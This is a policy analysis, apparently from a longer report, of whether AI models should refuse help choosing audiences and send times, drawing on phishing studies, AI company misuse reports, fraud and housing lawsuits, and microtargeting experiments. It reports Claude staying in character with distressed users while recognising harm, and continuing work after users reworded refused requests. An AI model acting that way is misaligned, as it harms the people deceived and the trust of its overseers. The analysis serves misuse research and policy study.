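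Like any rule that depends on the user's purpose, it also fails when the user hides that purpose. A scammer who asks only about retired people's email habits will learn when to email them, and so would the scam networks that choose victims by age or profession.

### Whether a refusal would achieve anything

The obvious objection to refusing is that the information is freely available. If anyone can find these hours in a marketing guide, a refusal delays a criminal by perhaps a minute.

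This is right if we consider only the hours. In the spear-phishing experiment, Heiding and colleagues sent their emails between 10:30 and 14:00 because a published book on phishing, *The Weakest Link*, recommended it, so an AI model that refused to discuss timing would not have slowed them down.

Gemini's hours may not be the best ones for a scam. Sender, another email company, compares several large datasets and finds broadly the same peak for opening marketing emails, mid-morning, but different peaks for clicks. Clicks peak between 8 and 9 p.m. in one dataset and between 7 and 8 a.m. in another, which has a second peak at 4 p.m. All of these click peaks fall outside Gemini's window, and a phishing email works only if the recipient clicks. However, the figures describe marketing lists in general, and retired people may differ.

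The objection is weaker when applied to a whole plan. Someone who has never run a scam may not know to consider send times, web addresses, or what the victim sees after typing in a card number. He could find each answer separately if he knew to look for it. An assistant that has already written the email can fit the answers to that fraud and point out steps he has missed.

There is some evidence that combining the steps of an attack is worth a lot of money to criminals. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large spear-phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for scam phone calls. In that study, 4,100 American adults heard or read scam calls, and 16.5% would or might have complied. At American wages, scam calls made by people lose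 money, but calls made by several of the AI voice models appear to be profitable. The paper identifies this low cost, rather than superhuman persuasion, as the main present risk.

These savings, however, come from help with slow work, such as researching people, writing to them and talking to them. Choosing when to send an email takes a scammer almost no time. Refusing only the timing question would therefore leave nearly all of the plan's value intact, whereas refusing every step would at least make the scammer look elsewhere for help with the slow work.

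The availability argument also covers only the benefit of refusing, which is small. If the conversation began with a request for a phishing email, refusing does little harm, because few honest people are asking, so even a small benefit justifies it. The timing question is also useful evidence. A curious person might ask what a phishing email looks like, but someone who then asks when to send it is probably thinking of sending it, and an investigator reviewing the account could consider that.

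### What timing added to the clicks

The California trial can't show whether any of the 12 clicks depended on when the emails were sent, because Heiding and Lermen did not compare send times. They also tested none of Gemini's emails. The two 2026 papers don't answer the question either. The spear-phishing experiment used older models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the voice study had no send times to vary. Neither repeated the timing question with newer chatbots, so they don't show whether Google's retraining changed Gemini's answer.

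Timing appears to affect clicks much less than the message does. In the spear-phishing study, all 101 participants got their emails within the same few hours of the day. A generic spam email drew clicks from 12% of its recipients, while personalised emails drew clicks from 54%, whether human experts or the AI software had written them. The message therefore made more than a fourfold difference with timing held steady. Foreman reports that marketers who test different send times gain 22% in engagement on average, which would turn 100 clicks into 122. The comparison is rough because the phishing participants were university students, while Foreman's figure comes from marketing lists.

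An experiment could directly measure how much a chatbot's timing advice helps a phishing email. Mailchimp describes the basic method, which is to send identical emails to similar groups at different times. Researchers would randomly assign older volunteers to receive the same phishing email at an hour the chatbot recommends, at 10 a.m., as a free marketing guide recommends, or at a random waking hour. The difference in clicks between the first and third groups would measure the effect of timing, and the difference between the first and second would measure what the chatbot adds to public advice. The second difference matters more for a refusal policy and may well be zero. The researchers should count clicks over a full week to include people who read their email late. They should also record who enters personal details on a dummy page, since a click alone costs nobody any money.

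The trial would have to be large. Suppose good timing raised the 4.5% click rate by Foreman's 22%, to about 5.5%. Researchers would need roughly 7,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. Even if good timing doubled the click rate, each group would need nearly 500 people, more than four times the California pool. Employers already send test emails on that scale, but the hours when office staff read email are a poor guide to when retired people do.

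## Influence operations and scams that used assistants to choose audiences and schedule posts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on scams and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) that they found among their users and shut down. In a few of these cases, an assistant helped choose whom to reach or when to post. In most, the assistant wrote and translated text, while people or other software chose the audience and timing.

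The reports are a poor guide to how common either kind of help is. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Each company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models.

### Claude's decisions for a hundred fake accounts

The clearest example of timing help comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook to push its clients' political messages. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. The operator used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real people's posts. Claude also wrote the comments in the persona's voice and language, and drafted prompts for image generators.

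The Hacker News (2025) reports at least four campaigns. Their themes included energy security for European readers, cultural identity for Iranians, and the claim that the United Arab Emirates is a better place for business than over-regulated Europe. Others promoted Albanian figures, or politicians and development projects in Kenya.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. That figure measures activity, so it doesn't show how many people answered, let alone changed their minds. No post went viral, but the operator apparently preferred long, steady contact to a brief burst of attention.

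A content rule has almost nothing to apply to here. Likes and decisions to ignore a post contain no words, and the comments mostly promoted moderate opinions that a real person could hold. The problem was that the hundred people expressing them did not exist. Claude had plenty of evidence of this, since it was keeping their personas consistent, and the operator had instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when accused of being bots. A purpose rule against fake accounts covers the likes as well as the comments.

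### Scammers who found their victims without ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) looks back at a Cambodian romance and investment scam that often targeted American men in their 40s in medical professions by replying to posts about golf. The original case study, OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), describes ChatGPT writing short public comments for accounts with pictures of young women and, more often, translating the private conversations that followed. It does not describe ChatGPT helping to choose the targets.

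OpenAI inferred the targeting from the men's public profiles and the number of golf posts. It doesn't report that anyone asked ChatGPT to find golfers or doctors. The scammers can't have cared much about timing, because some of the posts were months or years old when they replied.

In a newer scam, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait," scammers used a social network's advertising tools to target Indonesian men with expensive tastes, buying ads with keywords such as "golf," "yachts" and "fine dining." ChatGPT wrote the ads for a fake dating service. It also produced daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the amount the gang hoped to take in a final payment. The scammers calculated those amounts themselves.

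OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason people engaged with the scam, and that a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches people. It has similar evidence on political posts. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827.

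This is good evidence that distribution can matter far more than wording, but weak evidence for restricting an assistant's help with audiences. The big account had already gained its followers without ChatGPT's help, so it would still have had them if ChatGPT had refused to discuss audiences.

Some scammers don't need a target list, because the people who respond to their message are likely to be vulnerable. Another Cambodian operation posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. Anyone who answered the ads had probably been cheated already and was desperate to get the money back. The FBI warned that the scam exploited victims' emotional state and particularly affected the elderly. The operation was in effect selecting vulnerable people, but it used ChatGPT for translations, advertising text and forged lawyers' credentials. An assistant could refuse to produce the forgeries under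 a content rule, but a rule against targeting help would not apply to any of these requests.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the case closest to a plain targeting request. Investment scammers, very likely based in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America. They also asked how to hide their location and avoid the platforms' restrictions. Those last two questions are suspicious, but any private bank could ask for the advertising advice. If the scammers had asked only for that, a rule based on the user's purpose would have given ChatGPT no grounds to refuse.

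### Voters in Malaysia and informants in Syria

Choosing an audience was central to the help Claude gave in a case from Malaysia. According to Anthropic, a user linked to a technology company in Istanbul had Claude build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile and target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It concentrated on disputes over race, religion and royalty.

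Claude's other work for the platform included helping to engineer a network of about a thousand fake X accounts, rewriting other outlets' journalism for a fake news site, and working on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The operators could also set how many artificial views an account received, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign reached authentic communities. It put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads.

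Claude refused some of this work, objecting to one dossier as political defamation and to language that evoked a psychological operation. The user then negotiated milder wording and continued. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusal to sort the constituencies.

Anthropic linked a second operation to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile. The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. They also analysed about 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Claude also wrote as a real activist, imitating him after reading about 8,400 of his posts, then held live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't realise it wasn't him.

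The closest match to choosing people by their vulnerability is an operation to recruit informants, which Anthropic classes as surveillance. The operation was aligned with the Chinese government and wanted people in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. It collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude turned them into structured profiles. Some profiles described people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude scored candidates for approachability, drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and advised the operator during conversations. It declined requests for covert interrogation and for large-scale fake personas.

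### Schedules that needed no judgement

Operators who planned their posts in advance mostly used ordinary software. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. His program requested stories in fixed batches, and he had at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories by the time Anthropic banned him. A separate script uploaded the finished videos to YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead.

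The operator aimed the videos at rural supporters with limited literacy and wanted them to be simple enough that "even village people understand." Claude's recorded role was writing false news, and the posting schedule required almost no judgement, though the choice of audience could be seen as targeting vulnerable people.

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two networks that probably originated in China. They used ChatGPT mostly to produce comments and pictures about data centres raising electricity bills and about American tariffs. Neither network used it mainly to choose audiences or schedule posts. One also used it to work on internal reports, including one that discussed Facebook ads and the testing of topics, formats and audiences. Helping to write up such a plan is some help with targeting, though it is closer to clerical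 work than to strategy. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified got little or no engagement.

### What gave the operations away

Neither company says that the wording of a single message exposed any of these operations. Anthropic found the hundred fake accounts with its classifiers and its summaries of many conversations. It found the Malaysian platform through what it calls internal detections. It doesn't specify whether the voter files, the fake accounts or something else triggered those detections. That detail would show whether audience choice gives an earlier warning than other signs do.

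In one case, the timing of posts was a clue that sites were coordinated, but it was visible only on the internet, not in the chat with the assistant. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to an advertising agency in France. On 11 September 2025, those sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Claude had written and rewritten articles for the sites, but no single article would have revealed that the other sites existed.

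Tips from other companies also help AI developers find these operations. After OpenAI passed on a warning, Anthropic found a user mass-producing supposedly grassroots tweets in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A lead from Meta exposed a pro-Russian campaign in Africa.

An assistant used in a scam may have little evidence of it. In two weeks in April 2026, a network of more than 20 dating apps used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people who believed the service was fully human. Users paid to keep the conversations going. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that no individual conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the sampled conversations, including some with people who were seriously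 ill or distressed, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A rule against helping with targeting would not have applied, because no one asked Claude to choose the people it talked to.

### The two questions applied

| Operation | Would a content rule alone have caught the harm? | Lawful work that a targeting rule alone would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hundred fake accounts | Rarely | A museum deciding which online comments to answer today |
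| Golf and romance scam | Not the first comments, but probably the later lies about investments | Advertising a golf holiday to doctors over 40 |
| Ads for wealthy Latin Americans | Only if the ads made false promises | A private bank's advertising |
| Malaysian election platform | The dossiers and fake news, but not the voter profiles | Polling, academic research and honest canvassing |
| Profiles of Iranians | The impersonation, but not the profiles | A human rights group's records of arrests |
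| Informants in Syria | Perhaps the recruitment messages, but not the profiles | An aid agency looking for separated families in need |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Yes, nearly all of it | Plain-language news for rural readers |

Content rules are poor at catching the operations on this list. But every operation broke a rule about purpose, so neither company needed a targeting rule to justify a ban. Both companies prohibit fraud. Anthropic also prohibits covert profiling, and its new section on deceptive campaigns covers fake grassroots accounts.

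Such a rule might still have helped them act sooner. Anthropic points out that a social network usually sees an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see it while operators are still preparing it. Operators use Claude to plan a campaign, choose targets and write the material, and Anthropic trains its systems to detect signs of these tasks. It therefore already treats the choice of targets as a clue, and it can do so without prohibiting targeting. An investigator can look more closely at an account that uploads millions of voter records, find the thousand fake profiles, and ban the user for those. A pollster who uploaded the same records would not notice the review.

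A rule against targeting help might also give an assistant a reason to refuse when the user hides the deception. The Malaysian case is a rough test, because Anthropic's ban on personalized voter targeting was in force for the whole period the report covers, and Claude still helped build the system. The operators presented their platform as a defence against disinformation, and sorting census data by constituency may have looked like routine programming. Although the ban may have turned away other people who never appeared in a report, it did not stop the documented platform it fitted best.

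Refusing also has a limited effect once an assistant has written the software. Claude can refuse each time a user asks which voters should see a post, but a user who asks once for a program that makes this choice may never need to ask again. Anthropic met this problem in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Banning him stopped his development work but did not affect the system already in use.

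Refusing to plan a campaign can also fail to stop it, as OpenAI found with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan involved fake social media accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

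The refusal didn't require a rule about targeting, because the request described the deception openly. The later request to edit a status report is harder for any policy that separates kinds of help. Editing is only text work, so a model trained to refuse planning might still do it, but a rule based on purpose covers both requests. The report turned out to be useful to OpenAI because it included a hashtag that let investigators find the campaign's posts. Few of the posts had attracted any attention, and the most popular YouTube video the investigators found had four views.

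The Syrian case is the best argument for a narrow rule against targeting people because they are vulnerable. Claude refused to help with covert interrogation and mass-produced personas, which sound sinister, but it helped identify people whom debt or separation had made easier to recruit. Anthropic already bans covert profiling, but Claude didn't recognize this request as an example of it. A separate category would give Anthropic a reason to train Claude to notice requests for people who are both in hardship and easy to approach. An aid agency might use some of the same criteria, so Claude could first ask what the list is for, and an investigator could later compare the answer with the recruitment messages.

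## Court cases in which choosing the audience was the wrong

AI companies decide for themselves which requests break their policies, but courts and prosecutors have to explain why a choice of audience breaks the law. Three examples show how they have tried. Data companies sold mail fraudsters the names of people likely to fall for their letters, and those cases ended in admissions, guilty pleas and a jury verdict. An online bookmaker sent offers to a man with a gambling problem, who won his case in 2025 but lost on appeal in April 2026. Meta's advertising system helped decide who saw housing ads, and the company settled before any court ruled on its conduct.

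### Lists of people who answer scam letters

Between 2005 and 2018, three American marketing companies, Epsilon, KBM and Macromark, supplied names and addresses to people running mail frauds. The letters told recipients they had won a large prize or that a psychic had seen a vision about them, and asked for a fee, in some cases $20. Those who paid got nothing of value.

The fraudsters wrote the letters, and the data companies chose who would get them. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), the criminal charge against KBM, describes a database covering more than 100 million households. KBM's computer models compared each client's sales records with those of other clients to find people likely to respond to a mailing. Macromark, a broker, recommended existing lists. The best list for a fraudulent letter was usually one of people whom a similar letter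 had already cheated, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020). Macromark therefore kept samples of its clients' letters and used them to pick the lists.

Nobody had to ask for old or confused people, because a model that predicts who will answer a fake prize letter will find them anyway. The people who responded to KBM's deceptive clients were frequently elderly. This is a problem for a rule against selecting people who are vulnerable. The heating-grant firm had to ask for recently widowed people over 75, and an assistant could notice that. These fraudsters could ask for people who respond to offers like theirs, just as a company selling seeds by catalogue would.

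Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. It admitted that one of its units had knowingly sold fraudsters lists with data on more than 30 million consumers, according to the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. KBM settled for $42 million, with $33.5 million for victims and an $8.5 million criminal penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*. Both companies signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file a charge but suspend the case while the company keeps to agreed terms. Macromark pleaded guilty in September 2020. So did Norman Newman, one of its senior vice presidents, whose work caused more than $9.5 million in losses, according to the Department of Justice's *List Broker Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

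The charge in each case was conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors did not need to show that a data company had written, printed or posted any letters, because someone who knowingly agrees to help with a fraud is liable for the agreement. Selling the names of old people was not itself the offence. Charities and other honest clients, which supplied some of Epsilon's data, could lawfully have used the same kind of list for their own appeals.

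The companies' guilt therefore depended on what their employees knew, and KBM's employees knew a lot. One new client's sample letter promised the reader a bank check for $45,000. The general manager of the unit wrote back, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." When the Justice Department announced a major action against mail fraud aimed at the elderly, an employee emailed colleagues, "We know some of these guys!" KBM's finance department looked up another client online, found complaints that it was a scam, and declined to extend credit. The general manager and a vice president persuaded the finance controller to relent, and KBM then licensed more than 100,000 names to that client.

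Macromark's executives had warnings too. In February 2012 the owner of a mailing list wrote to one of them about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won. The owner had looked at the letter that Macromark's client wanted to send and refused to supply names for it. Macromark carried on, and in 2016 one of its executives advised a client on restructuring his company so that it could change names often and avoid the police.

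A federal jury in Colorado also tested this theory, and on 31 May 2024 it convicted two former Epsilon employees, a senior executive and a sales manager. The jury could convict them only if it found that they knew about the fraud, according to the law firm Olshan's note *Federal Authorities Crack Down on Mail Marketing Fraud*. By then Epsilon's fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted*, which works out to roughly $600 each. The convictions may not both stand, because judges at an appeal hearing in January 2026 questioned the conspiracy case against one of the two men, according to Konieczny (2026), *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*.

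The letters were false from the first line, so a content rule would easily have caught them if the fraudsters had asked for help writing them. But they asked the data companies for names, and a company with only a content rule would have had no reason to refuse. A rule against targeting help would have stopped them, along with nearly all of KBM's other business. KBM had at least 2,500 clients at any one time, and prosecutors counted somewhat more than a dozen whom its employees knew to be frauds.

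Suppose a fraudster gives an AI assistant a file of 60,000 past customers and asks it to find the 350,000 people in a larger file who most resemble them. The assistant would see names, ages, dates and many $20 payments. It would not see the letter, but it could ask for it. Such requests are normal in the mailing-list trade, where Macromark routinely asked for samples, and an honest client could answer in about a minute.

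The fraudster could deceive the assistant by sending a harmless letter instead of the real one, but this would leave a false statement in his account's records, which an investigator could compare with the letters victims later handed in. But the KBM case suggests that asking for the letter achieves nothing if the answer can't change the outcome, since KBM's staff read the letters, recognized them as scams and still supplied the names.

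### A gambler who ticked the boxes

In England, a man the courts call RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over marketing they sent him between 2017 and 2019. He was a problem gambler at the time and had recovered by early 2019. He argued that Sky Betting had tracked his behaviour, built a profile of him and sent him personalised offers that fed his compulsion, so that he gambled and lost more. His case did not depend on any of the offers being false.

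Sky Betting used statistical models to choose which customers to approach. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports that some models predicted which bingo customers would try side games, and others flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them. Coffee chains also send vouchers to their regulars, but in gambling the unusually active customers include people who can't stop.

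The company also had a system for identifying at-risk customers and stopping their marketing. Its models classified RTM as a "high-value" customer but never as risky enough for the marketing to stop. The trial judge, quoted in Computer Weekly, explained that RTM's means were too modest for him to set off the financial triggers.

The outcome of the trial depended on whether RTM had consented to the company's marketing. English law, following European law, forbids marketing emails to individuals without their consent, with some exceptions. The company said RTM had consented, and its records showed that he had ticked the boxes in its revised privacy notice in April 2018 and chosen to keep his marketing preferences as they were. He said he did not remember doing so, and that if he had ticked anything, it was to make the text go away.

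Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for him in 2025. She accepted that he had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but held that the law required more. He had to have really understood and wanted what he was agreeing to, or freely chosen not to find out, and the company had to have adequate evidence of one or the other. She found that his consent fell short because of his gambling problem, though she thought it might be a close case. The cookies and the marketing were therefore unlawful, and the profiling was too, because its only purpose in his case was to support the marketing.

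If that ruling had stood, it would have been a striking precedent for a rule on targeting. It would have been lawful to send an email to one customer but unlawful to send the same email to another who had ticked the same boxes, because the second customer had a weakness the sender might not have known about.

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* on all five grounds. Lord Justice Warby (2026), with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the test for consent is objective. A court looks for a clear indication of agreement, typically a ticked box, and asks whether it was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It judges this from the dealings between the company and its customers. A particular customer's state of mind doesn't matter, and neither does whether he was vulnerable.

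Warby relied on the legislation, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and so as something a person does rather than a state of mind. He found that European case law and regulators' guidance supported this reading. He also objected that no company could design a system that complied with the trial judge's test, because some customers will always have an addiction that the company cannot know about. The same problem would arise for sellers of alcohol, and lawyers at the hearing suggested the example of a customer who ticks a box at gunpoint. Warby thought that if existing safeguards leave problem gamblers exposed, filling the gap is a job for the legislature.

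The company and the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had proposed a middle position, that a gambling problem might undermine consent if the company knew or ought to have known of it. Warby rejected this too, because consent is something the customer gives, and the company's state of mind can't determine whether he gave it. But he suggested that knowledge could matter elsewhere in the law, since using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something was compromising the person's ability to choose.

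The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, which still has to decide RTM's claims about unfairness. The finding that the profiling was unlawful because the consent failed no longer stands, but no court has yet ruled that the profiling was lawful. At the trial, one of Sky Betting's lawyers conceded that a gambling firm could not use its "legitimate interests," an alternative to consent, to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The trial judge made no finding on whether Sky Betting had such grounds. Guildford notes in *The Data Brief* that RTM might also try to take the consent question further.

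Warby's argument about consent is convincing, since a ticked box would mean little if its validity depended on facts that only the customer knew. It is less convincing as a general defence of companies that profile their customers. A corner shop can't know which customers are addicted, but a firm that ranks customers by how intensely they gamble already holds much of the evidence. Heavy spending doesn't prove addiction, since a rich man may lose £500 a week without trouble. That is presumably why the dispute about fairness will concern what Sky Betting ought to have known as well as what it did know.

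An assistant might be in a similar position. Suppose a marketing analyst at a betting company uploads 20,000 customer records, with the time and size of every deposit, and asks which customers would respond best to a free bet. The offer is genuine, so a rule about message content wouldn't apply. The assistant would see that some customers make several deposits in a row at four in the morning, in growing amounts, but it would not see a diagnosis. It could ask whether the company has removed customers who have excluded themselves from gambling or whom its staff have flagged, and it could offer to leave out those with the most worrying patterns.

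Refusing all help with targeting would be worse in one respect, because it would also block the staff who need to sort the same records by the same signs to decide which customers should get no marketing. RTM's complaint could even be restated as a complaint about bad targeting, since a better list of people to exclude would have kept him off the marketing list.

### Housing advertisements that some people never saw

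In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act. The Act bans discrimination in housing, including in advertising, on grounds such as race, sex, religion, disability and having children. The advertisements themselves might show only a flat and its rent, but the people wronged were those who never received them.

The department objected to three parts of the process. The first was that Meta let advertisers include or exclude people using categories related to protected traits. The second was a tool originally called lookalike audiences, which takes an advertiser's list of existing customers and finds other users who resemble them. If a landlord's tenants are nearly all white, the users it finds may be mostly white as well, even though the landlord never mentioned race. Meta had changed the tool for housing advertisements in 2019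 and renamed it Special Ad Audiences, but the department alleged that it still took protected traits into account.

The remaining part was delivery, which happens after the advertiser has chosen an audience. An advertiser may select two million people but have the budget to reach only 20,000. Meta's system then decides which 20,000 see the ad, partly through an auction against other advertisers and partly by predicting who is likely to respond.

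In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had measured what that step can do. They bought Facebook advertisements with identical targeting settings and looked at who received them. In the most extreme results, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for jobs in the lumber industry, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Housing advertisements also reached different racial mixes depending on what they showed.

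To find the cause of the skew, the researchers raised the budget, and the share of women in the audience increased. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete for them. The researchers also used almost fully transparent pictures, which looked blank to people but were still readable by software. Delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's system must have been reacting to the picture itself before any person could.

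This is strong evidence that an advertiser with neutral settings can get a skewed audience. It doesn't show how many people missed out on a home as a result. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers inferred it by using voter records to build audiences in which a user's region indicated race.

The transparent pictures also make it harder to separate content from targeting. Someone who asks an assistant only for a picture to go with an advertisement for a flat hasn't asked for help with targeting, but the choice of picture may affect who sees the advertisement.

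Meta settled on the day the department filed its complaint. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing by the end of 2022, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected traits, and to pay $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Act. It also had to build a new delivery system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those of everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, and adjusts Meta's bidding to narrow the gap. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than ten percentage points for most of the advertisements covered. An outside reviewer checked the results.

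The agreement and the court's oversight of it were due to run until 27 June 2026, so Meta's obligations under it have ended unless the parties extended them. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. However, one of the government's theories was disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. An executive order in April 2025 required federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Meta's delivery system broke the law.

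A content rule would not have prevented any of this. A rule against all targeting help would have prevented the lookalike audiences, but it would also have blocked work that makes housing fairer. Federal rules dating from 1972 required developers of subsidised housing to direct some of their advertising at the groups least likely to apply. An assistant can't help with that unless it is allowed to consider who those groups are.

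Suppose a letting agent gives an assistant records of 500 reliable tenants and asks it to pick the 5,000 most similar people from a list of 80,000 enquiries. The agent may sincerely want tenants who pay on time. The assistant could drop the obvious columns, such as sex and number of children, and ask why the agent needs the postcode. But first names and previous addresses might still reveal much of the same information.

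Questions about motive don't help much with this request, because an honest agent has no bad motive to reveal. The assistant would do better to check its own output. If a third of the 80,000 enquirers have children but only a tenth of the 5,000 selected do, it can report the difference and suggest contacting everyone who meets the published income requirement. It can't check delivery in the same way, because it never learns who Facebook shows the advertisement to. It can only warn the agent that the settings on the screen don't fully determine this.

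### How much the chooser had to know

The data companies in the mail-fraud cases were guilty because they knew about the fraud. If KBM's employees had honestly believed that their client sold real prizes, supplying the same 100,000 names would still have helped the fraud, but KBM would not have joined a conspiracy. In the gambling case, what the company knew turned out to be irrelevant to consent. It may still decide whether the company used RTM's data fairly, and for that question it might be enough that the company should have known. Under the disparate impact theory in the Meta case, the government did not have to prove knowledge or intent by anyone at Meta.

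These differences match the harms fairly well. Someone plans a fraud, and it would be unreasonable to hold every supplier responsible for it, including the company that sold the stamps. Someone who loses the chance of a flat because of a skewed audience is harmed even if nobody intended it, and she probably never finds out. The gambler falls between them, because the company's offer harms him only through a weakness that the company may or may not have been able to see.

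An AI company that took the mail-fraud standard as its whole policy would have an incentive to build an assistant that never asks what a letter says, because guilt under that standard depends on knowledge. American courts limit this incentive by treating someone who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact much like someone who knows it. The law is also unsettled on whether an AI company "knows" what its model has read. KBM's general manager read the letter himself, but an AI company's model might read ten thousand such letters before any employee saw one.

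A usage policy doesn't have to copy the legal standard, because the consequences are much less serious. A list broker who is convicted may go to prison, so a jury needs proof of what he knew. If an assistant asks a client who wants 350,000 names about the letter, the client loses a minute, and even a mistaken refusal is far less serious than a conviction. An assistant can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs. The finance controller at KBM did so when he declined to extend credit because of a few complaints on Google. He was right to decline, but his colleagues changed his mind.

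## Experiments on how much political targeting adds to a message

In the court cases, somebody lost something specific, such as a fee, a bet or the chance of a flat, but a voter who gets a well-chosen leaflet from an honest candidate has no comparable loss. The case for restricting political targeting therefore depends heavily on whether targeting makes messages more persuasive, which OpenAI said in January 2024 that it did not yet know. Several large experiments published since then give fairly clear results on tailoring messages, but much less evidence on choosing whom to contact and when.

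### Isolating the effect of tailoring

The useful test of targeting compares a tailored message with the best single message a campaign could send to everyone, because that is the campaign's real alternative. Comparing a tailored message with no message shows very little about targeting, since almost any competent message persuades some people. Experiments can also test a message tailored to the wrong person. If a letter written for a young Democrat works just as well on an old Republican, the fit between the letter and the reader isn't what persuades.

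Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both comparisons with 8,587 American adults. They had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments, each on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Some participants read an argument written for a general reader. Others read an argument based on up to nine true facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. A smaller group read arguments based on false facts, and a control group read nothing.

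The general argument moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points compared with the control group. Correct tailoring moved it by 4.83 points and wrong tailoring by 3.12. Only the gap between the general argument and wrong tailoring was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't reliably help. On sanctions against China, correct tailoring did clearly worse than the general argument, moving opinion by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the general argument.

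In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a campaign would have gained nothing by using either tailored version instead of the general argument. Had they tested only the two tailored versions, the difference between 4.83 and 3.12 would have looked like a modest benefit from tailoring. One of their explanations is that GPT-4 may have reduced each group to a stereotype, which would put off readers who don't fit it.

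### Studies that found a benefit

The best evidence of a benefit from targeting comes from a 2022 experiment with video ads, which Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues published in 2023. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. More than 23,000 people watched one of many ads about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or got only basic information. The researchers used the responses to find the best ad overall and to train a model that predicted which ad would work on whom. Then they showed more than 5,000 new people the best ad, a random ad or the ad that the model picked for them.

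Picking the ad by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. A 70% increase can still be small in absolute terms. If the best ad moved 2% of viewers, targeted ads would move 3.4%.

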